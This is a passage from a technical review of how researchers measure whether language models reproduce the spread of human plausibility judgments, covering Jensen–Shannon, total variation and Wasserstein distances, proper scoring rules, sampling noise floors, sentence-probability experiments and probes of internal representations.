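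Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.064 for model A and 0.051 for model B, so B is slightly closer to people. The sum of squared differences is 0.145 for A and 0.180 for B, which makes A closer. Total variation is the same for both, so three reasonable measures lead to three different conclusions. Jensen–Shannon divergence favors B because it weighs relative changes more heavily, and A gives "contradicts" only a fifth of the share that people give it.

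Readers also have to check which version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence a paper reports. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses natural logarithms (maximum 0.69) in some tables, base-2 logarithms (maximum 1) in another, and the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, elsewhere. The same result for model A could therefore be reported as 0.06, 0.09, 0.25 or 0.30. Total variation doesn't have this problem. Many papers report both measures, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does when comparing inference from text with inference from images.

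Neither measure takes account of any order among the answers. Suppose everyone rates a statement at 50 out of 100. A model that always rates it 55 and a model that always rates it 95 both have the maximum total variation distance of 1, because neither ever gives the rating that people gave. The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the average number of points by which one would have to move the ratings to turn one distribution into the other. It is 5 for the first model and 45 for the second. For answers on an ordered scale with steps of 1, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares $F$:

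$$W_1(p,q)=\sum_k\bigl|F_p(k)-F_q(k)\bigr|$$

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how models judge the urgency of medical cases on four ordered levels, uses Wasserstein distance because a miss by three levels should count for more than a miss by one. Kamath and colleagues use it for their 0-to-100 ratings because Kullback–Leibler divergence requires people and models to use the same parts of the scale, and they may not. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the competition on learning from disagreement, switched to Wasserstein distance for rating scales and to Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for yes-or-no answers. Its organizers had previously used cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$, but dropped it after one of them, Giulia Rizzi, showed with colleagues in 2024 that it behaves oddly. One problem is that a perfect model's cross-entropy equals the human entropy, 0.90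 in the example above, so the same score can be excellent on one set of items and poor on another.

Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether a model's ratings are shifted or have too little spread. If half of the people rate a statement 40 and half rate it 60, a model that always gives 50 is at a distance of 10. A model that gives 50 half of the time and 70 the other half is also at a distance of 10, though its ratings have the same spread as the people's and are just 10 points too high.

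Kamath and colleagues compare spread directly using differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous scales. They prefer it to variance because variance is largest when people split between the two ends of the scale, even though the answers then cluster tightly around two values. A drawback is that differential entropy falls without limit as ratings become more alike, so it has no finite value for a model that gives the same number every time.

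### Correlations across items

Correlations instead measure whether the model and the people order the items similarly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, correlate the variance of the model's judgments with the variance of people's. For yes-or-no questions, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when people split evenly, so a high correlation means that the model is least certain about the items that divide people most.

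Ni and colleagues give examples in which correlating variances misses large errors. If the human shares of "yes" on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model gives 0.1 and 0.2, the variances correlate perfectly, although the model is 30 points off on both. A model that gives 0.8 where the human share is 0.2 has the right variance but the opposite majority answer. The distance between the model's shares and the human shares can also mislead. If the human shares are 0.33 and 0.40, a model that gives 0.40 and 0.33 is off by 7 points on each item, and a model that gives 0.15 and 0.40 is off by 9 on average. The first model is closer, but only the second ranks the items correctly by how much they divide people. Ni and colleagues therefore report both measures.

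With graded ratings, the simplest comparison is to correlate the model's mean rating for each item with the human mean. This ignores how much ratings of the same item vary, and whether people split into groups with opposing views. A model can have a correlation of 1 even if it gives the same rating every time it sees an item, or if its ratings are all 10 points too high. Adding statements that are obviously likely or obviously unlikely also raises the correlation, because nearly any model can tell those apart, but the match on disputed statements may remain poor.

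### Is distribution error a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of their distribution error is that it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades probabilities against the actual outcome, with lower scores being better. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can expect the lowest score by reporting them.

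One way to check the claim is to grade a model against a single person's answer. That answer, $y$, amounts to a distribution with all its probability on $y$, and its total variation distance from the model's distribution is $1-q_y$. If a share $p_k$ of people give answer $k$, the expected distance is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-q_k)=1-\sum_k p_kq_k$$

Each bit of probability that the model puts on answer $k$ lowers this in proportion to $p_k$. The lowest value therefore comes from putting all the probability on the commonest answer. The table compares this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences from the single answer, for the item on which people answer 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

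| Probabilities reported | Expected total variation distance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All on "supports" | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Model A | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Exact human shares | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The exact human shares do worse than the overconfident model A by total variation, but they do best by the Brier score, which is proper. The claim is therefore false for single answers. Up to a constant, $1-q_y$ is the linear score. *Properization* (2018) credits Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with the proof that this score is improper, and Baan and colleagues cite that same 2007 paper for the benefits of proper scoring rules.

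Baan and colleagues instead compare the model with the shares of 100 people who gave each answer. If those shares exactly matched the population's, the distance would be zero for a matching model and positive for every other. But with small surveys the flaw returns, and a wrong probability can score better than the correct one. Suppose 90 percent of a population would say "yes", and five people answer. In 59 percent of such surveys, all five say "yes". The correct probability, 0.9, has an expected distance of 0.118 from the survey, while a probability of 1 has an expected distance of only 0.100. With 100 people, the expected distance is 0.024 for the correct probability and still 0.100 for a probability of 1.

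Even with a large survey, total variation distance can favor overconfidence if the model can't tell some items apart. Suppose everyone answers "yes" to seven of ten items and "no" to the other three, and the model can't distinguish between the ten. Giving "yes" a probability of 1 on every item leads to an average distance of 0.30, while giving it 0.7, the actual share of "yes" answers, leads to 0.42. Ferrer and Ramos show with simulated data that the mean of a set of distributions is the forecast with the smallest average squared distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence from them, but not the one with the smallest average absolute distance. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists total variation among the alternatives to distances that come from scoring rules. Total variation is still a clear way to describe how far a model is from people, but a squared or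 logarithmic score is safer for choosing between models or training one, because neither favors overconfidence.

### The distance of a perfect model

Surveys only estimate the shares in a population. If a share $p$ of the population would give an answer, the share in a random sample of $n$ people has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This error creates a distance even when there is nothing wrong with the model. An error with standard error $s$ has an average size of about $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or $0.8s$. Summing over the answers and halving gives the total variation distance to expect from a model that knows the population's shares exactly:

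$$E[\text{TV}]\approx\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

| People per item | Standard error, share of 0.5 | Standard error, share of 0.9 | Perfect model's distance when shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If only five people judged each item, even a perfect model would appear about as far from the survey results as the temperature-scaled RoBERTa was from the judgments of 100 people. A distance therefore means little unless we know how many people judged each item. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who compare models with groups of as few as 20 survey respondents, found that noise in small groups can produce false findings. They recommend that every such study report the noise floor, which is the distance a perfect model would show.

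The noise floor depends on how close the model is to the true share, so one cannot subtract a fixed amount for it. If people split evenly and a model gives 0.9, errors in the survey raise the measured distance about as often as they lower it, and it averages 0.4, which is correct. Errors in both directions add to the distance only when the model is close to the true share. With squared differences, sampling adds exactly $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)/n$ on average whatever the model gives, so a researcher can estimate that amount and subtract it.

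Sampling a model's answers adds the same kind of error to the model's side of the comparison. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, puts the average error at 1.8 percentage points for 500 independent yes-or-no replies to an evenly divided question. But many of its simulated respondents shared a prompt. There were as few as 57 distinct prompts, and counting only those raises the average error to as much as 5.3 points.

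Measuring how much people disagree takes more people than measuring the share who choose each answer. If a share $p$ of people would choose an answer, the variance measured from a survey of $n$ people is on average only $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance $p(1-p)$, or four fifths of it with five people. This shortfall is proportionally the same for every item, so it doesn't affect a correlation across items, but the sampling noise lowers it. Kohli drew smaller samples from the 100 ChaosNLI labels for each item and found that entropy computed from 3 labels correlated at 0.44 with entropy computed from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with 10 labels and 0.85 with 20. A model whose entropy matched the 100-label figure exactly would have a correlation of only 0.44 with a three-person survey, and a reader could easily mistake it for a mediocre model.

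Telling two models apart also takes many ratings. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a statistically significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. For a fixed total number of ratings, using more raters per item helped more than using more items for mean absolute error and Wasserstein distance. Using more items helped more when the researchers counted the items on which each model was closer to the human ratings.

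### Human baselines

The noise floor assumes that people are random draws from one stable population. A human baseline drops part of that assumption by measuring how well other people reproduce the group's answers. The result depends heavily on how many people are in the baseline. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a single person's answer is 0.54 away from the group on average, farther than model A or model B. One answer can't express a split, so this doesn't show that the models represent the group better than its own members do.

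For each ChaosNLI pair, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes, treated the resulting shares as the predictions of an "as-good-as-it-realistically-gets" classifier, and measured their distance from all 100 votes. They did this twice and compared how the distances were distributed across pairs. The two human groups had nearly identical distributions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's distribution diverged from the first human group's by 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling.

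They point out that the figures for RoBERTa are 150 to 170 times the human one. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the two human groups differ only by chance. With more items, the 0.004 would shrink towards zero and the ratio would grow without limit, even if the people and the model stayed the same. Average distances give a better sense of scale. For an item with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, twenty votes drawn from the 100 would be about 0.10 away from the full set, compared with RoBERTa's average of 0.22 to 0.26.

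Drawing the 20 votes from the same 100 also makes the baseline distance slightly smaller, because each group is partly compared with itself. Twenty new people would be about 0.12 away from the 100 votes, and RoBERTa still does worse than that. A model can do better than the baseline, since a perfect model would be only 0.05 away.

Recruiting new people is a stronger check, because it also picks up differences between groups. Kamath and colleagues had 30 new participants rate 30 of their 210 items. The new mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, and the correlation was 0.97 with another 30 people and slightly different wording. They also found no statistically significant difference between the old and new distributions for any item. This is weak evidence that the distributions match, because with about 30 people in each group, the test they used detects a difference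 only if the cumulative shares differ by roughly 0.35 at some point on the scale. The new ratings are more useful as a baseline, because the Wasserstein distance between a model and people should be compared with the distance between two groups of people.

A raw distance between model and human answers is hard to interpret without knowing how much people disagree with one another. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and models gave to passages from speeches. The combined answers of several models were at a total variation distance of 0.49 from the human labels, compared with 0.75 for randomized answers. But people differed from one another nearly as much as the models differed from them. When the researchers randomly split the human annotators into two groups, ten times over, the groups were 0.45 apart on average.

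Splitting a group in half makes this baseline lenient, because each half is small and noisy. Two halves of a 100-person survey are about twice as far apart as a perfect model is from the whole survey, so a model can equal the baseline and still have a real error. The choice of categories also affects the comparison. When the German study merged its detailed labels into a few broad ones, the distance between people fell to 0.19, but the distance between models and people fell only to 0.32. The gap between the two distances grew from 0.04 to 0.13, although the models and annotators were the same.

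## Experiments on the probability of the sentence itself

A sentence's probability can't be compared directly with the share of people who give a particular answer. Experiments that use sentence probabilities therefore test only whether a model gives higher probabilities to the sentences that people find more plausible.

Well before today's language models, researchers tried to predict plausibility by counting how often words occur together in text. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), these counts correlated moderately with people's plausibility ratings, at least for common word pairs. A language model might do better because it can also score combinations that nobody has written before.

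### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, mainly on pairs of sentences that use the same words but swap the roles. In 128 pairs, the swap usually makes the event impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it only makes the event unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny. People rated how likely each sentence was to occur in the real world from 1 to 7, with about 23 ratings per sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher probability, and people get it right if they give that sentence the higher average rating.

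The models got 93 to 98 percent of the impossible pairs right and 74 to 84 percent of the unlikely ones. People scored 100 and 95 percent. Kauf and colleagues dropped participants who didn't rate the possible events at least one point above the impossible ones, which partly explains the perfect score. That filter didn't use the unlikely pairs, where the gap between people and models is larger.

The gap also appears when both sentences have a person acting on a thing and the less plausible event is only unusual. In a further 395 pairs of this kind, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, the models got 86 to 93 percent right, compared with 99 percent for people. Kauf and colleagues suggest that text makes it easy to learn what a verb requires, such as that buyers are alive. Text is less reliable for learning how common an event is, since people write a lot about unusual events and hardly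 ever about impossible ones.

Ordering the two sentences in a pair correctly is also much easier than matching people's ratings of them. Across individual sentences, the models' scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.59 on average for the impossible pairs and only 0.17 for the unlikely pairs. On a common scale from 0 to 1, swapping the nouns to make an event impossible lowered people's ratings by 0.78 on average and the models' scores by 0.19. When the swap made the event unlikely, the drops were 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models.

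Much of the remaining variation in the models' scores came from the wording. The probabilities of the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence were positively correlated, at 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the model and the type of pair, while people's ratings of the two versions were not. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, so that an instructor purchased a computer, people's ratings of the original and reworded sentences correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. The models' scores were more consistent when the sentence changed from active to passive, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93.

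The closer people's average ratings of the two sentences in a pair were, the fewer models got the pair right. At least three of the five models got 19 pairs wrong, and on four of those, people's average ratings also went against the expected order. One of the four was about whether an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist or the reverse. But four of the five models also failed on "The craftsman taught the trainee", which people rated far above its reversal. Close averages also don't necessarily mean that people disagree, since everyone may think that orderlies and dentists assist each other about equally often.

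### Scoring the sentence or asking the question

Kauf and colleagues (2024) compared sentence probabilities with answers to direct questions. They used three models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral, Falcon and a smaller version of MPT, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Sentence probability was similarly accurate for all six, at 93 to 97 percent on the impossible pairs and 71 to 82 percent on the unlikely ones. Direct questions gave inconsistent results, and Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts.

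Instruction-tuned Mistral was the exception, scoring 84 percent on the unlikely pairs when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible, compared with 73 percent from its sentence probabilities. The base version scored 82 percent from its sentence probabilities, so instruction tuning had made them less useful. The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was plausible, instruction-tuned Mistral judged both sentences in a pair correctly only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

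A second experiment added context. "The girl had a little beak" is odd alone but makes sense after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary. Across 100 such items, the critical word ("beak") was more probable after the helpful context than after an unhelpful one in 90 to 99 percent of cases. The whole sentence was more probable in only 76 to 84 percent. After an unexpected word, a model can give the following words even higher probabilities than it would in the sensible story, which partly offsets the low probability of the unexpected word. Testers who know which word is critical therefore get better results by scoring that word alone.

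Kauf and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested nine newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and confirmed that they give ordinary words higher probabilities than odd ones, such as "shovel" rather than "fork" as the tool for digging a hole. Word and sentence probabilities are therefore still a usable test of ordinary plausibility.

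It is less clear that sentence probability works better than direct questions. Liu and colleagues took their materials from studies of reading times, in which people who have just been told that Mary is a surprising person tend to read that she dug a hole with a fork more easily than that she dug it with a shovel. All nine models still gave "shovel" a higher probability than "fork", although the remark about Mary raised the probability of "fork". When Liu and colleagues asked reasoning models for explicit judgments, the models did favor "fork", as people do, provided the context contained a clear cue such as the word "surprising".

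Liu and colleagues' study doesn't settle which method is better on the original pairs, because ease of reading isn't the same as plausibility and they didn't repeat the four prompts from 2024. But the 2024 result depended heavily on two small models that couldn't handle the questions at all, so it isn't a good reason to prefer sentence probabilities for a current model that can. Testers can't use sentence probabilities with the strongest commercial models, because the interfaces to those models don't give probabilities for sentences that a tester supplies.

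### From probable to inconceivable

The pairs so far contrast two levels of plausibility, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) used four in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 opening phrases, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each an ending that makes the event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. An inconceivable ending puts an abstract thing where the phrase needs a physical one.

They then ran two surveys. In one, 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. In the other, 50 people answered questions such as "How likely is it for someone to bake a cake inside a sigh?" on a slider from 0 to 100.

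| Category | Ending of "baking a cake inside" | Answers that matched the intended category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96 percent | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55 percent | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63 percent | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83 percent | 4.2 |

When people didn't choose the intended category, they mostly chose a neighboring one. They called 36 percent of the improbable events probable and 24 percent of the impossible ones nonsense. They could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they rated both as almost equally unlikely, and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

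The five models were three sizes of GPT-2, from 2019, and two of Llama 3, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each ending, given the opening phrase. In every model, the averages fell in the expected order, from probable down to inconceivable, with ungrammatical endings such as "baking a cake inside grasp" lowest. Each step down was statistically reliable after the researchers controlled for how often the ending occurs in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Frequency should have worked against this result, since the inconceivable endings were more common in that collection than the others.

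For comparison, Hu and colleagues scored the endings with a program that only counts how often token sequences occur in the same collection. It failed to separate any of the four categories, so the models had learned more than which exact phrases people write. OLMo, a model whose developers published versions saved during training, separated impossible events from inconceivable ones before it separated improbable events from impossible ones.

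The models' order agrees with the survey in which people sorted the events, but not with the one in which they rated how likely the events were. The models separate two categories that people put together at the bottom of the slider. Hu and colleagues think people and models most likely reach similar distinctions in different ways. A person may reject baking a cake inside a sigh without estimating any probability, as a computer program rejects the square root of a dog, while a model assigns it a lower probability.

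People may still see differences in likelihood that the slider's linear scale is too coarse to show. If someone thought one event had a chance of one in a million and another one in a trillion, they should set the slider to 0.0001 and 0.0000000001, which nobody could tell apart. On a logarithmic scale the difference is large, since the natural logarithms of the two chances differ by 13.8. Hu and colleagues suggest having people rank inconceivable events instead, and Lepori and colleagues use average ranks of this kind for 12 sentences. Without such data, the models' finer distinctions among the least likely events could reflect either differences that people would recognize or accidents of wording. The models' scores varied widely among individual impossible and inconceivable events, nearly all of which people rated close to zero, so wording probably accounts for some of this variation.

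The improbable events matter most for ambiguous plausibility, but the evidence on them is thin. Model scores strongly predicted people's ratings across all 280 events, but a model could achieve this just by separating clear cases, such as ovens from freezers and sighs. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the scores predict which improbable events divide people. The 55 percent in the table also doesn't show how much people disagreed about any one event. They may have split over most of the events, or they may have agreed on each one and put nearly half in other categories.

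Hu and colleagues also ask why their models separated probable from improbable events so well when earlier models had trouble with sentences about boys and nannies. They suggest that their items depend on physical knowledge, which allows fewer exceptions than social knowledge does. For example, a story in which an actor wins a battle is easy to imagine, but it is harder to think of many in which someone chills a drink with snow.

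### When related words favor the impossible sentence

Another possible reason is that likely events usually involve related words. "Cake" is related to "oven" and, a little less closely, to "airfryer". *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separates the likelihood of the event from the relatedness of the words by using sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". A patient or a guest could also discover a cure, though neither is typical, while a medication or a stamp could not. "Patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence, but "guest" and "stamp" are not.

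The table gives the percentage of 154 English pairs in which the possible sentence had the higher probability. Each range runs from the worst to the best of the 40 base models whose scores Michaelov and colleagues list.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100 percent |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98 percent |
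| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99 percent |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79 percent |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85 percent |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43 percent |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. Models also tended to give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the version with "explorer". On 57 Mandarin pairs of the same kind, the best model scored exactly 50 percent and the worst 22 percent.

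Larger models did no better on the guest-and-medication pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model family at 20 points during training. Accuracy rose with size and training on the easier comparisons, but on these pairs the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, ended at 30 percent and the largest, with 12 billion, at 29 percent. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a fairly recent model, had the lowest score in the table, while an older Gemma with 7 billion scored 41 percent.

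In the study that the English sentences come from, participants rated the impossible versions as clearly less plausible than the possible ones. So on these items, the versions that people find less plausible have the higher probability.

The models may still know that brakes can't write parking tickets. Base models are trained to predict text, and a text about a car and a parking ticket may well be more likely to mention a brake than an explorer. Michaelov and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models and didn't ask the models any questions, because they wanted to know whether world knowledge guides prediction. Their result is strong evidence against treating sentence probabilities as a direct measure of plausibility, but weaker evidence about what a model would answer if asked. They also tested only one kind of impossibility, a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one.

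The result also casts some doubt on the four categories. Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each ending was but not for how closely it was related to the opening phrase. Detergent is more related to washing hair than a rainbow is, and a boulder is more related to smashing a pumpkin than a leaf or a number is. The order from probable to inconceivable may therefore partly reflect how related the endings are to the opening phrase. The program that counted sequences can't rule this out, because two words can be related without often appearing next to each other.

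### Ambiguous sentences in Turkish

The experiments above compare two sentences, one of which is designed to be more plausible. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) instead tests whether plausibility guides the choice between two readings of the same sentence. In one example, a fashion model has a bodyguard, and one of them ran away from reporters. Turkish puts "who ran away from reporters" before both nouns, so it can grammatically describe either person. World knowledge favors the fashion model, but a bodyguard could run away too.

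Half of the 40 sentences favored the owner, like the fashion model here, and half favored the person who belongs to the owner, like the bodyguard. Karakaş had 86 native speakers read each sentence and choose who was meant. He tested the language models by comparing the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, each of which fits only one reading.

| | Chose the "bodyguard" noun when plausibility favored the owner | Chose it when plausibility favored the "bodyguard" noun | Shift in percentage points |
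|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3 percent | 65.2 percent | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30 percent | 30 percent | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 50 percent | 60 percent | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 90 percent | 70 percent | −20 |

How often people chose a reading correlated closely with separate ratings of its plausibility (rank correlation 0.85). None of the three models shifted reliably in the right direction, and Qwen3, the strongest of them, shifted in the wrong direction.

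The Qwen3 result is based on only 20 sentences, ten of each kind, so a single sentence changes the percentage for its kind by ten points. With so few sentences, even a shift from 30 to 70 percent, about as large as the human one, would not be statistically significant (p = 0.18 by the test Karakaş uses). When he compared the size of Qwen3's preferences instead of counting its choices, he did find a significant difference in the wrong direction (p ≈ 0.03). The other two models were tested on all 40 sentences, enough to detect a shift as large as the human one, but both models are small.

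The percentages also measure different things. The human figures are averages over people who disagreed about the same sentence, whereas a model makes one choice per sentence by picking the more probable continuation. A model that always picked the more popular reading could shift by far more than 38.9 points, so the sizes of the shifts are weak evidence about calibration to human disagreement. Only their direction is informative, and for these models it is no evidence that plausibility guided the score.

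### What else the number contains

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* argues that the probability of a grammatical sentence depends mainly on its message. The probability therefore contains information about plausibility, but a message can be probable because the event is common, because people like to talk about it, or because it fits the topic. The choice of words also affects the sentence's probability.

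The effects of word frequency and length are the easiest to remove. Suppose a model gives the following invented log-probabilities to four sentences of five tokens each. The third column is the sum of the words' log-probabilities based only on each word's overall frequency.

| Sentence | Log-probability | From word frequency alone | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | −30 | −45 | 3.0 |
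| The laptop bought the teacher. | −37 | −45 | 1.6 |
| The instructor purchased the computer. | −38 | −53 | 3.0 |
| The computer purchased the instructor. | −46 | −53 | 1.4 |

Within each pair, the plausible sentence has the higher log-probability. Across pairs the order breaks down, because a laptop buying a teacher scores higher than an instructor purchasing a computer. The last column puts this right. It uses a correction called SLOR, which subtracts the word-frequency part and divides by the number of tokens:

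$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log p_{\text{model}}(s)-\log p_{\text{words}}(s)}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Results are less clear-cut for real sentences. Linguists have mostly tested SLOR on acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds, not how plausible the event is. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) notes that an earlier study found SLOR to be the best predictor of people's judgments, but reports that SLOR did poorly with other models. *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) reviews that earlier work and concludes that corrected probabilities clearly beat simple baselines but generally do much worse than people.

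A simpler correction for length is to average over tokens, as Hu and colleagues and Karakaş do. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) corrects for length with perplexity, which is the same average on a different scale. But averaging can introduce a bias toward words that are split into several tokens. If a model splits a rare word into three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, the average log-probability is −2.4, because the rest of the word is easy to guess after its beginning. A word that is just as improbable overall but forms a single token gets −7.1. This may matter particularly in Turkish, where models often split words because of their long strings of endings.

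Relatedness is harder to remove. In a regression on the English pairs, Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency, relatedness and typicality each affected whether a model favored the possible sentence, even after accounting for the other two. SLOR corrects for frequency but not relatedness, so it would score "explorer" above "brake" only if "brake" were a much more common word. A tester can choose new items in which both endings are equally related to the context, but this doesn't help with existing items or correct the score itself. Liu and colleagues computed word probabilities from earlier layers of the models, which had matched human reading better in previous research, but this didn't change their findings.

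Mathematical adjustments to a model's output can't undo reporting bias, because they would require knowing how often events happen as well as how often people mention them. Still, the lower scores for improbable events in the four-category experiment show that models partly overcome this bias. Kauf and colleagues (2022) suggest adding information from outside ordinary text, such as images or facts that people have deliberately written down.

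Fiction and figures of speech cause a similar problem. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is a very probable ending for a sentence about a wizard plucking a scale from his fire-breathing companion, although dragons don't exist. The researchers told their participants to take every event literally, but a tester who only adds up log-probabilities can't give a model that instruction.

Even with a fully corrected score, researchers would still have to fit it to human answers to estimate what share of people would give a particular answer. Lepori and colleagues compared sentence probabilities with readouts of models' internal states and found that the readouts separated the categories better.

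## Experiments on representations inside the model

A sentence's probability depends on more than its plausibility, but a model may still compute something closer to plausibility while calculating that probability. In the published version of their study, Kauf and colleagues (2023) reported that plausibility helps organize a model's internal representations of sentences. Lepori and colleagues extended this work to more categories and models, and tested whether the representations also predict how people's judgments of an item are divided.

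### Making a difference vector

Lepori and colleagues took their pairs from the four-category experiment. Four categories make six pairings, and each pairing has its own difference vector, the average difference between the activations at the final full stops of the two sentences. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two invented ones are enough to show what the averaging does:

| Pair | Probable sentence | Impossible sentence | Difference |
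|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling a drink with ice or fire | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Building a bridge out of steel or soup | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Average | | | (3, 0) |

The second entry changes in opposite directions in the two pairs, so it averages to zero, while the first changes in the same direction in both and remains. Suppose "Someone cleaned a car" has activations (4, 4) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" has (1, 5). The tester multiplies each by the average, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 12 for the car and 3 for the cloud, so the tester classifies the car sentence as the probable one.

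Each layer yields a different vector, so Lepori and colleagues had to choose a layer. They divided the pairs into five parts, computed the vector from four of them, and checked how often it correctly ordered the two sentences in each pair of the fifth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and picked the layer with the best result, or the median layer if several tied. Then they recomputed the vector at that layer from all the pairs.

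### Sentences of a new kind

All the inconceivable endings in these pairs are abstract nouns, such as "sigh" and "yesterday". A vector made from them might only separate abstract nouns from concrete ones, so Lepori and colleagues tried the vectors on three sets of sentences that other researchers had written. The Goulding sentences include events that break the rules of biology rather than physics, such as a birth with two wings. The teacher-and-laptop pairs include a laptop buying a teacher, although only a living thing can buy something. Kauf and colleagues call this impossible, while Lepori and colleagues count it as inconceivable. The sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used add a misleading association, as when a microscope rather than a traveler funds scientific research.

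In the five of the 11 models that had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every comparison, and sometimes much better. In sentences like the one about the microscope, the related words systematically skewed sentence probability toward the wrong answer, as in the earlier study, but the vectors still identified the possible event. Both methods did well on the teacher-and-laptop pairs. Of the methods Lepori and colleagues tried, only the vectors worked on both sets.

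Brown University's press release *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports about 85 percent accuracy in separating improbable from impossible events. Of the three new sets, only the Goulding sentences include both categories, so the evidence that this distinction carries over to new material comes from that set alone. None of the three includes both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector for that pair has not been tested on new material.

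The vectors worked less well in the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in these models covers both sentences that put an abstract noun where a physical thing belongs and sentences that put a lifeless thing where a person belongs. But size may not be the only reason for the difference. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while all five larger ones belong to the much newer Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. Only two of the smaller models are recent, which is too few to separate the effect of size from that of age.

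Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions also appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training progressed, and as layers got deeper. Models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable events from improbable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones. Adults disagree over this last distinction when they classify staying awake for five days.

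### Predicting how people split

A tester can classify a pair of sentences by checking which one scores higher, so the effects of whatever they have in common cancel out. Predicting the share of people who call a statement possible is harder because it requires scoring unrelated statements on the same scale.

Lepori and colleagues used three surveys. The first is the survey in which people sorted events into the four categories. The second is the Goulding survey, in which adults answered "possible" or "impossible". In the third, people said whether probable and inconceivable sentences were "total nonsense". It comes from *Making Sense of Nonsense* (2025), a follow-up by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, who created the four categories.

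Each sentence gets three scores, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, from the vectors for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. For a survey with two answers, the regression turns them into a predicted share:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_3)}}$$

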